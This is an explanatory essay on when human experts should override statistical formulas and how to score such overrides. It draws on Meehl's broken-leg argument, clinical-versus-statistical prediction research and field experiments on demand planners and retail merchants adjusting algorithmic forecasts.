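# When experts override formulas: measuring whether it helps, and limiting it to where it does

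## When an expert may overrule a formula, and how to score it

In the study of judgment, a formula is any fixed rule that turns recorded facts into a prediction or a recommendation, such as a points table or an AI model. One of the oldest comes from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Most institutions that use a formula also let an expert depart from it. This permission is called discretion, and each departure is called an override.

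In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as clinicians do when both work from the same facts. He still thought a clinician should sometimes overrule a formula, and he took up the question of when in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* His example has become the standard one. A table gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the prediction to nearly zero, but the table can't account for it because it has no entry for broken legs. A broken-leg case is one in which the expert knows a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain. Adding every such fact to a formula is impossible because, as Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl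 pointed out in a 1989 review in *Science*, the list of events that might intervene has no end.

Clinicians embraced the broken-leg example more eagerly than Meehl liked, and his 1957 paper gives four reasons why most clinical hunches do not resemble it. A psychologist might, for example, overrule a parole table because he senses buried hostility in a prisoner. First, anyone can check whether a leg is broken, but the hostility is itself an inference. Second, a great deal of shared experience confirms that a broken leg almost always keeps people at home, and nobody has comparable evidence about what buried hostility does. Third, the leg has the same effect whatever else is true of the professor, while the effect of hostility may depend on the prisoner's friends, age and drinking. Fourth, predicting a new crime from hostility requires a good deal of theory, whereas no contested theory is needed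 to predict a missed film from a fracture. Meehl concluded that one should overrule the formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

A rule of overriding the formula "very seldom" is hard to apply, because a clinician with a strong hunch tends to feel that he is looking at a broken leg. Meehl proposed that the clinician record each prediction and how sure he is of it, then check against the outcomes how often he was right when he was very sure. If his high-confidence predictions prove better than the formula's, he may override it in those cases; otherwise his confidence is no reason to listen to him. Meehl had already made the point in the closing lines of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes: when a clinician says "this time I'm surer," the reply is to count how often he has been right when he felt surer. Modern override records are a slightly fuller version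 of what Meehl proposed, listing the formula's recommendation, the expert's decision, the stated reason and the outcome.

### Experts who saw the formula's answer

A few researchers, the best known being Lewis Goldberg, ran something close to Meehl's test in the laboratory. Goldberg used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on ten clinical scales and several validity scales. The task was to say from the profile alone whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and compares the result with a cut-off. It was right on 70% of 861 profiles. The 29 judges averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. Judges who later saw the rule's output, and were free to ignore it, were still less accurate than the rule.

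Dana Leli and Susan Filskov got a similar result in 1984 for the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction. Their rule was right in 83% of cases. Two groups of clinicians who were given the rule's result, and were free to reject it, were right in 68% and 75% of cases, so both would have done better by always following the rule.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) offers an explanation for why a trained person who starts from a good answer might make it worse. It splits a judgment into three parts. The first is a steady weighing of the facts, which a simple sum can imitate. The second is noise, which makes the same judge answer differently when given the same profile on another day. The third is the judge's consistent departures from any simple sum, where intuition and pattern recognition should show up. In the studies the paper reviews, only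 the steady weighing correlates with what actually happened. The formula already does roughly that weighing, so an expert who adjusts its answer mostly adds noise and departures that are unrelated to accuracy. For example, in 1970 Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 psychologists' own judgments, and in 26 cases the formula diagnosed patients better than the psychologist it imitated.

Goldberg's judges saw only the profile, and his rule used the scores on that profile, so no judge could have known about a broken leg. The result establishes that experts gain nothing by re-weighing facts that the formula has already weighed. These experiments don't show how experts would do with private information, meaning whatever the expert knows about a case and the formula does not.

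Two other tests come closer. In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, people guessed which candidate had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award in seasons between 1940 and 1961. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following that rule every time would have produced 14 right answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. The experts did worse even though they were more likely to remember who had won, which is decisive private information.

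The other test took place in a real admissions office. Dawes had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could eliminate 55% of the applicants whom the University of Oregon's psychology department considered and later rejected, without losing anyone it had accepted. Before the department relied on the cut-off, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed it, then secretly included those below it who seemed to have some special strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough for a chance of admission. The strengths were broken legs in a sense, but they were too common to change any decisions, because for each applicant below the cut-off who had one, another above it had a comparable one.

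Dawes and colleagues conclude that experts who are allowed to adjust a formula's output do worse than the formula alone, but they rightly caution that "the number of contexts studied is small."

### The count of 136 studies

People who argue against overrides usually cite a much larger body of evidence. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies in which a human and a formula predicted the same cases and the formula never had more information than the human. The subjects ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equally accurate in 64, and the human was clearly more accurate in 8. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among those 8 and attributed them to chance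 and to the extra information that the humans sometimes had.

Formulas also did better in later meta-analyses, though by somewhat different margins. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Recht also cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which the statistical method did better in 52%, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

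This evidence is impressive, but most of it doesn't measure overrides. The typical study compares an expert's unaided predictions on every case with the formula's. An override study would show the expert the formula's answer, which he would follow most of the time and depart from in cases he chose. Someone who loses to the formula over 1,000 cases might still beat it on the 50 where he would have overruled it. The field's vocabulary has made this difference easy to miss. *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, defines a formula's output that somebody has adjusted by judgment as a clinical prediction, and adds that there is no "hybrid". That is a reasonable way to keep the categories distinct, but it groups a doctor who changes one recommendation in a hundred with a doctor who never looks at the formula.

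The count also depends on what each side knew. Dawes and colleagues report that formulas win very consistently when both sides have identical facts. The exceptions, which come mainly from medicine, tend to be studies where the doctor knew more. In one, a hospital's critical-care fellow predicted patients' survival better than APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive care, but the fellow had also examined the patients and taken their histories. That makes the study a poor test of which method combines facts better, but it is still the right comparison for deciding whether the fellow may override the score, because in practice the fellow will always have seen the patient.

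### The break-even rate

Overrides can be scored by counting the correct answers they gain and lose. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, and that a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. An expert overrides it in 100 of them and is right in 40. Because there are only two possible answers, the formula was right in the other 60. The overrides therefore gain 40 correct answers and lose 60, which lowers the total from 700 to 680 and accuracy from 70% to 68%.

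In general, if an expert overrides *k* times and a share *r* of those overrides is right, the number of correct decisions changes by

*kr* − *k*(1 − *r*) = *k*(2*r* − 1).

This is zero when *r* is one half. That is the break-even rate, the share of overrides that must be right for overriding to do no net harm. It doesn't depend on the formula's overall accuracy, though people tend to assume that a better formula raises it. The break-even rate is 50% whether the formula is right in 70% of cases or in 95%.

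Breaking even is harder against a more accurate formula. An expert who chose cases to override at random would be right in 30% of them against the 70% formula and in 5% against the 95% one. To break even, he has to find a group of cases in which the formula is wrong at least half the time, and a good formula has fewer such groups. The expert in the example was right in 40% of his overrides, well above the 30% expected from choosing at random, so he has some ability to spot the formula's mistakes. But he was still wrong in most of them, so his employer would do better to stop letting him override the formula.

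(With three or more possible answers both parties can be wrong at once, and the 50% figure no longer holds. The comparison is then simply whether the expert was right more often than the formula in the cases he overrode.)

So far every mistake has cost the same, which is seldom true. Let *a* be the cost of a wrong override and *b* the cost of wrongly following the formula, and let *p* be the chance that the formula is wrong in the case at hand. If the expert overrides, he does damage only when the formula was right, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If he follows the formula, he does damage only when it was wrong, so the expected cost is *pb*. Overriding pays when

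(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If both errors are equally bad, this gives one half again. But suppose an emergency department uses a formula to sort patients with chest pain, and sending home someone with a heart attack is nine times as bad as admitting someone who doesn't need a bed. If the formula recommends sending a patient home and the doctor wants to admit, wrongly following the formula is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, so the doctor should override once the chance that the formula is wrong passes a break-even rate of 10%. The break-even rate rises to 90% when the formula recommends admission and the doctor wants to send the patient home.

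Counting how often a doctor's overrides are right can therefore mislead. Suppose a formula would admit 100 patients, 12 of whom are having a heart attack, and missing a heart attack does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary admission. A doctor who sends all 100 home is right 88% of the time. He avoids 88 units of harm from unnecessary admissions but causes 12 × 9 = 108 units by missing heart attacks, a net loss of 20 units. An override record needs to count overrides that send patients home separately from those that admit them.

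In a blog post on the medical case, MacIver (2011) draws a practical rule from the asymmetry, which is that the doctor may add patients to those the formula would admit but never remove any. However bad the doctor's reasoning, everyone the formula would have admitted still gets in, so no additional heart attack goes untreated. MacIver calls this strictly better even if total errors rise. The safeguard follows from the inequality while there are spare beds, as he stipulates, because *a* is then close to zero. Once an unnecessary admission displaces somebody else, *a* is larger, and the doctor's extra admissions have to clear *a*/(*a* + *b*) like any other override.

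### Three things that get in the way

These calculations only work if we can tell whether the expert or the formula was right, which requires knowing what would have happened if the expert had followed the formula. This is easy for a pure prediction because the guess doesn't affect the outcome. The same player would have won the baseball award whatever anyone guessed. But a decision changes what happens next, so we often can't see how the formula's choice would have turned out.

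A judge who detains a defendant whom the formula would have released never finds out how that defendant would have behaved. The outcome is missing because the decision prevented it. Dawes and colleagues discuss a subtler case, a study of violence on a psychiatric ward in which the clinicians' predictions looked poor. Staff may have acted on the predictions by taking precautions, and a precaution that works makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. They also discuss a study of Pennsylvania parole, in which the interviewers' ratings predicted almost nothing about the people released (the highest correlation with any outcome was .06). Perhaps the interviewers were good at spotting those who should stay in prison, whose conduct on release nobody observed. Dawes and colleagues are impatient with such defences because each study needs a new one and none comes with data. That seems fair as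 a reading of the whole literature, but a single parole board that wants to know about its own overrides cannot dismiss the problem so quickly. Researchers on bail have partly got round it by comparing judges to whom courts assign cases more or less at random.

A doctor who admits every borderline patient will catch more heart attacks than the formula does. She may look like a gifted diagnostician, though she is no better than the formula at telling those patients apart. She has a threshold preference, which is a wish to be stricter or more lenient overall, rather than skill in telling cases apart. The hospital could get the same result by lowering the formula's cut-off. Her preference may be sound, in which case the hospital should adopt it for everyone, but it doesn't justify letting her choose case by case.

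An expert may also have made too few overrides to judge. If an expert overrides ten times and is right in seven, someone who flipped a coin each time would do at least that well about one time in six. An expert with a real but modest edge may need hundreds of overrides to show it, and one who follows Meehl's advice to override very seldom will take longest to collect them.

### The case against selective defection

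The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout take the strictest position against overriding formulas. They call overriding a formula in some cases and following it in the rest "selective defection". In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), they report that experts who may override a formula "inevitably find more broken leg examples than there really are", and they would restrict overriding to very unusual circumstances. They explain their reasoning at length in a chapter of their 2005 book, *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*.

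Part of the reason is psychological. According to Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, people readily accept that a formula does better in the long run but deny that it is right about the case in front of them. Experts rarely hear about their failures, so they trust their judgment in general. This makes them confident in each particular judgment, which in turn strengthens their general trust. A professor who has interviewed and hired many junior colleagues sees that they are good and credits the interviews, but he has no control group of people hired without an interview, who might have been better. Bishop and Trout also cite an experiment in which people named the most common causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and between 85% and 90% of the time when they gave odds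 between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1.

Those figures show that stated confidence is greatly inflated, so nobody should accept "I'm certain" at face value. But the people who claimed longer odds were right more often. Their confidence therefore carried some information about accuracy, which is enough to start Meehl's ledger.

Their other argument is that if the formula is more reliable than the expert, it is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, so replacing its answer with the expert's must lower reliability in the long run. For yes-or-no questions, the premise does imply that the formula is more likely to be right across all disagreements taken together, but it doesn't imply this for a chosen subset of them. The table is an invented example that uses Goldberg's overall figures, 70% for the formula and 62% for the judge, and assumes that the two disagree in 300 out of 1,000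 cases.

| Cases | Number | Formula right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer | 700 | 510 | 510 |
| They disagree, expert very sure | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| They disagree, expert less sure | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 700 | 620 |

As Bishop and Trout say, an expert who overrode the formula at every disagreement would lower accuracy, here from 70% to 62%. If he overrode it only when he was very sure, he would raise accuracy to 72%. An expert can therefore predict worse than the formula overall and still be a useful check on it. Laboratory results suggest that real experts usually don't have a row like the middle one when they have only the facts the formula uses. The many studies in which experts do worse than formulas overall can't settle whether they have such a row, because the expert in this example does worse overall too.

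Bishop and Trout allow an exception for formulas they call grounded, meaning that we have a theory of why they work. One such formula predicts the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue score and a magnetic resonance image, and doctors understand well why three of the four matter. An expert with a proven theory, especially one that points to a fact outside the formula, can sometimes improve on the formula by selectively overruling it. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, because the expert needs both a fact the formula leaves out and a trustworthy link from that fact to the outcome.

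They warn that such victories are likely to be temporary, since someone can usually add the expert's fact to the formula. For example, the fellow at the bedside predicted better than the intensive-care score APACHE-II, but by 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, was better than that kind of bedside judgment at predicting survival to discharge. Hillel Einhorn's old study of Hodgkin's disease illustrates how experts and formulas can divide the work. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also gave an overall verdict on severity. The verdicts were almost unrelated to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, modestly. The pathologists had seen something real in the slides but combined their observations poorly. On this view, an override is best treated as a report of a missing variable, and the record should include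 the expert's reason so that somebody can test it.

For formulas without a theory behind them, Bishop and Trout regard selective defection as deeply suspect, even when the formula is used in a setting unlike the one it was developed in. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item score that researchers developed mainly on violent psychiatric patients in Canada. They consider using it on violent offenders in India, where, as far as they knew, nobody had tested it. They think the formula will probably do worse there than in Canada, but that this doesn't justify overruling it, because the expert is also judging in an unfamiliar setting, with only the expert's own confidence to support the judgment. That seems right as a default at first, but it becomes a poor excuse for not testing the score once outcomes start to arrive.

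### Whether averages rig the contest

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts this evidence but thinks the formulas were bound to win. He argues that once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average score, the best method is to predict from past averages, which is what a statistical formula does. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method in advance.

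His proof starts by grouping people who have the same recorded facts, *x*. Let *q* be the share of a group for whom the outcome, say a new offence, occurs. Everybody in a group has to get the same prediction, since by assumption there is nothing to tell them apart. The group's average score then depends only on *q* and the prediction, so the best prediction depends only on *q*, and an ideal predictor needs only a table of these rates. If the score counts correct answers, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common. If it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, the best prediction is *q* itself.

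If 30 of 100 people with identical records reoffend, predicting "no offence" for all of them gives 70 correct answers. A psychologist who cannot tell them apart, but believes that 20 of them will reoffend, will on average be right about 6 of those 20 and wrong about 14, which lowers the total to 62. Under the proof's assumptions, an override can at best match the formula's accuracy, and otherwise reduces it.

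The expert loses because of the rule that people with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction, not because of the averaging that Recht emphasizes. That rule assumes the expert has no private information. Without that assumption, an expert can beat the formula even when scored on averages. Suppose the psychologist knows something that is not in the file, and 14 of the 20 people he picks out go on to reoffend. Overriding the formula for those 20 gains 14 correct answers and loses 6, raising the total from 70 to 78. Similarly, if the professor's leg is broken on 10 Fridays in 1,000, an observer who overrides the table on those 10 will have the better average. Overrides raise the average score when private information identifies a subgroup in which most cases go against the formula's prediction, and lower it when the expert is wrong more than half the time. This is another way to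 derive the break-even rate.

The proof also doesn't settle in advance whether actual formulas are more accurate than experts, because it describes the best predictor somebody could construct after seeing all the outcomes. Real formulas rely on old rates. Recht himself stresses how quickly those become outdated as populations change, yet some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Nothing in the mathematics guaranteed that Burgess's sum of 21 zeros and ones would beat a prison psychiatrist in 1928. It took a count of the outcomes to show that the sum did about as well as the better of the two psychiatrists on each kind of prediction.

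Recht's argument is stronger on what the score leaves out. Meehl's comparison covers questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data and a measure agreed on beforehand. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no such measure records. Suppose a formula marks a defendant as a risk, but a judge releases him because his children would lose their home if he were detained. If he then fails to appear, a tally of missed court dates will count the override as an error, though the judge may well have been right by her own standards. To get credit for that, she would have to record what she was trying to achieve before the outcome was known. Otherwise, any judge could claim the same credit by offering a reason afterwards.

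## Demand planners and store managers who adjust forecasts

A company that forecasts its March shampoo sales learns in April how much it sold. It can then compare actual sales with both the formula's forecast and the staff's adjusted forecast, so it doesn't have the missing outcomes that make bail decisions hard to study. Staff also override the formula constantly, which gives researchers many cases to analyze.

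Forecasts usually start with software that extrapolates from past sales. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure. If the forecast was 100 units, sales were 110 and the software closes a fifth of the gap, the next forecast is 102. This calculation leaves out anything that has not yet affected sales, such as a half-price promotion planned for next month. A demand planner therefore reviews the forecast, often in a meeting with people from sales, marketing and production, and may change it. A promotion that the planner knows about but the software has no record of is close to a broken-leg case, but planners also make many changes without any such knowledge.

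### Forecast value added

Companies commonly score these adjustments by forecast value added, which is the error of the statistical forecast minus the error of the final one. Suppose the statistical forecast is 100 units, the planner raises it to 110, and the company sells 104. The statistical forecast was off by 4 and the final one by 6, so the value added is 4 − 6 = −2. The planner correctly expected sales above 100 units but raised the forecast too far, making it less accurate.

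With a yes-or-no prediction, an override is either right or wrong. A change to a number also has to be about the right size. If the statistical forecast is off by *e* and the planner moves it by *d* in the right direction, the value added is

*e* − |*e* − *d*|,

which is positive as long as *d* is less than 2*e*. In the example *e* is 4, so the planner could have added anything up to 8 units without doing harm, and would have gained most by adding exactly 4. A move in the wrong direction always loses the full *d*.

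Doherty (2024), in a critique hosted by the software vendor Lokad, describes a fuller version in which the company also compares the statistical forecast with a very simple benchmark and scores each contributor's change separately. Doherty objects that the score doesn't show whether a forecast improved for the reason the planner had in mind. A planner who raises the ice-cream forecast because of a promotion gets full credit even if the promotion fails and sales rise because of a heatwave. Such luck should mostly even out over hundreds of changes, but a company that wants to know which reasons to trust still has to record them.

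### Sixty thousand forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the accuracy of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with and without planners' changes. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

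*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version, breaks these results down. Three of the companies were manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The table covers those changes. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the averages exclude a small share of extreme values.

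| Planner's change | Number | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 4,013 | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 34% |
| Lowered the forecast | 3,392 | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% | 28% |

The forecasts that planners lowered became much more accurate. The ones they raised got worse on average but slightly better at the median, because a minority of the increases made forecasts far less accurate. Before the increases, these forecasts were typically about 10% too low, and afterwards they were about 9% too high. The planners had found products that the software was underestimating, but they raised the forecasts by about twice as much as needed.

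About a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. The researchers found no sign that planners had foreseen a real event, such as a promotion, and put its effect in the wrong month. When planners raised a forecast right after a change in the wrong direction, 43% of those increases were also in the wrong direction. The more likely cause is optimism, which *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) links to the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

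The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between increases and cuts, though. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100% of sales, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount, so a few wild increases can greatly raise the average error. The scoring also compares forecasts with sales rather than demand. If a planner cuts a forecast from 600 to 500 and the factory makes only 500, the company can sell at most 500, so the cut will look accurate even if customers wanted 600. Cuts beat increases by only six percentage points on the simpler test of whether the change went in the right direction.

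Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if planners had only been allowed to lower forecasts. But the larger figure matches the average gain on just the forecasts that planners lowered, while the smaller one covers all 7,405 that they changed. Averaged over all 7,405, the gain from allowing only cuts is about 9 points, still more than double what the planners achieved. However, few companies could accept a rule that stops planners from raising a forecast for a promotion.

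At the fourth company, a national retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were often estimating how much stock to hold so that they would rarely run out. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. This is a threshold preference, but forecast value added counts it as a bad prediction. The preference may have been sensible, but nobody at the company had worked out what risk of running out was worth accepting. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners forecast demand first and then make a separate allowance for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

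The score also depends on how good the software was. Fildes and colleagues describe the companies' statistical models as "far removed from best practice", and nobody had tuned them properly. When the retailer's forecasters lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 41% to 28%, but assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's would have given an error of about 25%. The forecasters were compensating for poor software, and the retailer could have gained more by fixing it.

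### Why planners keep making small changes

Large changes did better partly because planners more often got the direction right. Among the manufacturers' increases, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. Among the cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make big changes only when they have good information, because senior managers may question a big change that goes wrong, and make small ones to hedge when the information is doubtful.

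A success rate of 55% is barely worth the effort. If a planner moves each forecast by 2 units and never overshoots, the average gain is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2 units. Small changes also can't do much harm. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of all changes in later months of data, overall accuracy did not improve.

More recent evidence is no more favorable. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Cuts usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were again more likely to do harm. From the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) report in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* that planners made poor use of relevant information and appeared to respond to irrelevant factors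 instead.

People seem to make some small changes to show that they have done some work. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the later ones once they are tired and feel they have justified the meeting. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

Planners also find explanations for random movements in sales. If sales rose before one price increase but not before the previous one, a planner may decide that customers were stocking up the second time and were worried about interest rates the first time. The software's forecast will then look wrong to the planner. More information doesn't necessarily help. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which forecasters received the average effect of a promotion on sales,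 together with other facts and comments. The extra material distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted it.

In a 1995 experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept changing forecasts even after Lim and O'Connor showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners at the four companies rarely had feedback that clear. Three of the companies had software with a field for notes, but the planners could not use their notes to explain their changes. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said that their companies recorded the reasons for changes, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of their four companies did so effectively.

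Store managers adjust automatic recommendations in much the same way. A talk abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes managers who delayed orders that a restocking system recommended, rushed to place orders it did not recommend, and inflated the quantities. Managers may stop following a tool even after it produces good results. According to IESE Business School, managers at the clothing chain Zara who followed a tool for pricing clearance stock raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a pilot, but managers started ignoring the tool after Zara introduced it worldwide.

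### Leaving permission to chance

Stocking decisions are harder to score than forecasts, because a shop that stops carrying a product never finds out how much of it would have sold.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) avoided this problem in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* with a randomised trial at a car parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, based on local car registrations, weather and sales history. Its merchants, the employees who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. For each product in the trial, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and let the merchant's decision stand in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's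 *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

Because the stores that followed the merchant were chosen at random, the difference in profit measures the effect of allowing overrides. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products still new to the market, by more than 23% according to the university. The losses came from mature and declining products, which were the vast majority of products. When the researchers varied assumptions such as the cost of holding stock, the overall loss was sometimes only weakly significant, but the merchants' advantage on new products held up every time.

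Merchants may have done well with new products because they could ask suppliers about parts that had no sales history for the tool to use. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy the parts directly from the manufacturers, so suppliers know which parts are selling before an independent retailer does. People at the company confirmed in interviews that merchants and suppliers discussed this all the time. Those conversations presumably helped much less with a part the retailer had been selling for ten years, yet merchants were as free to override the tool on old parts as on new ones.

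A later experiment had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, worked with a US car-parts chain that used an algorithm to set stock levels from a demand forecast. The study covered 17,476 products. For some of them, the chain's 24 participating merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it, while for the rest the algorithm used the unchanged forecast. Profit was 4.92% higher on average for the products whose forecasts merchants could change.

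Merchants helped most with products with high margins, little sales history or a large supplier. The researchers attribute this to motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant has more reason to take care with a high-margin product, more room to improve a forecast based on little data, and probably better information from a large supplier.

The gains were also concentrated in a small share of the products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the gross margin they had earned the previous year, the top tenth accounted for about 66% of the total benefit and the top fifth for 97%. Merchants reduced profit in two of the lower tenths, and in most of the others the difference was too small to be sure of. A chain with the same pattern could let its merchants adjust forecasts for only the top fifth of its products and keep nearly all of the benefit.

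Merchants had different roles in the two experiments, which probably explains much of the gap between a loss of 5.77% and a gain of 4.92%. In the earlier experiment, they could only veto the tool's final decisions to remove a product, so anyone reluctant to give up on products would repeatedly make the same mistake. In the later one, they could raise or lower a forecast, and the algorithm still decided how much stock that forecast justified. The earlier experiment also covered only products that the tool had already flagged as poor performers. New products can't explain the whole gap, because they made up just 3% of the range in the later experiment and merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins. Nobody has tried both arrangements on the same products, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

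Flicker (2025), published in a special issue of *Management Science*, provides some support for using a manager's forecast but leaving the final decision to a formula. Flicker's method corrects the manager's forecast for bias and uses the result to calculate the order. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that this method did better across eight experiments than either the managers' own orders or the algorithms they were compared with.

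Merchants may also override a tool for reasons that have little to do with what will sell. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Jen Choi and three colleagues in FM magazine, describes another study of a car-parts retailer, this one without random assignment. Managers overrode the stocking tool about 48% of the time, and in 38% of all decisions they probably overrode it when they should not have. Their overrides did help with new products and products with volatile demand. But some stores had independent owners, who worried more about cash and suspected that the tool was a ploy to sell them stock. For those stores, 37% of overrides reduced the tool's recommendation, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. These reductions often kept out products that would probably have sold.

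### When a worse forecast earns more

The planner who raised a forecast from 100 to 110 when sales were going to be 104 made it less accurate, but the change could still save the shop money. Suppose the shop stocks exactly what it forecasts, and loses $20 on every sale it misses and $2 on every unit left over. With 100 units, it misses four sales and loses $80. With 110, it has six units left over and loses $12, so the planner's change leaves it $68 better off.

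Accuracy and profit can also disagree because an error costs more on some products than on others. Kesavan and colleagues measured both. For established products, the average squared error was almost identical whether merchants could adjust the forecast (2.25) or not (2.26), so a company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the merchants were wasting their time. In fact, their forecasts were better than the algorithm's for products with high margins and worse for products with low margins. The two roughly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. In money they did not, because merchants raised profit on the high-margin products and made no detectable difference on the rest. (The changes in accuracy are themselves uncertain, and the one for low-margin products could easily be chance.)

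Forecast value added is therefore a reasonable first check on a planner's predictions, but it can't show whether a company should let the planner make them. To decide that, the company needs to know what each kind of error costs or to run an experiment that measures profit directly.

### Blending two forecasts in a fixed ratio

Even a merchant who knows something useful can make forecasts worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error on a product, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let *η* be the merchant's change. The final error is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

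var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The changes add var(*η*) whatever the merchant knows. They reduce the total variance only if they offset enough of the algorithm's errors, which requires cov(*ε*, *η*) to be below −½ var(*η*). In the experiment, var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065. The merchants' changes therefore added about 2,361 and removed about 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770. If the changes had been the same size but the covariance half as strong, they would have made the forecasts worse.

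To pass this test, a person has to make large changes when well informed and hardly any at other times. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend instead to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything the algorithm does not. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a planner always averages the software's forecast with his own. In an ordinary month, the software forecasts 100 units, he has a feeling that sales will be 120, and he enters 110. His feeling comes from the same sales history the software used, so he should have left the forecast at 100. The next month the software again forecasts 100, but a large customer has just told him about an extra order, so he expects 200. He enters 150, when he should have entered something close to 200. Telling him to trust the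 software more would improve the first forecast but make the second worse.

Shrinking every adjustment by the same ratio can make some forecasts worse. Fildes and colleagues used the companies' own data to test a mechanical correction that halved every change a planner had made. At the retailer, halving the increases reduced the average error on those forecasts from about 48% to 39%, because forecasters had been raising them too far. Halving the cuts raised the average error on those forecasts from about 24% to 28%, because the cuts had mostly been justified.

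Balakrishnan and colleagues ran three experiments in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. According to the introduction to the special issue, participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and departed from it too much when that information was not. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm uses, which the researchers call feature transparency, reduced this bias by helping them judge when their own information justified a departure. For example, a planner who learns that the software uses price and season but has no data on competitors can see that the forecast already reflects the approach of Christmas but not a rival's closure.

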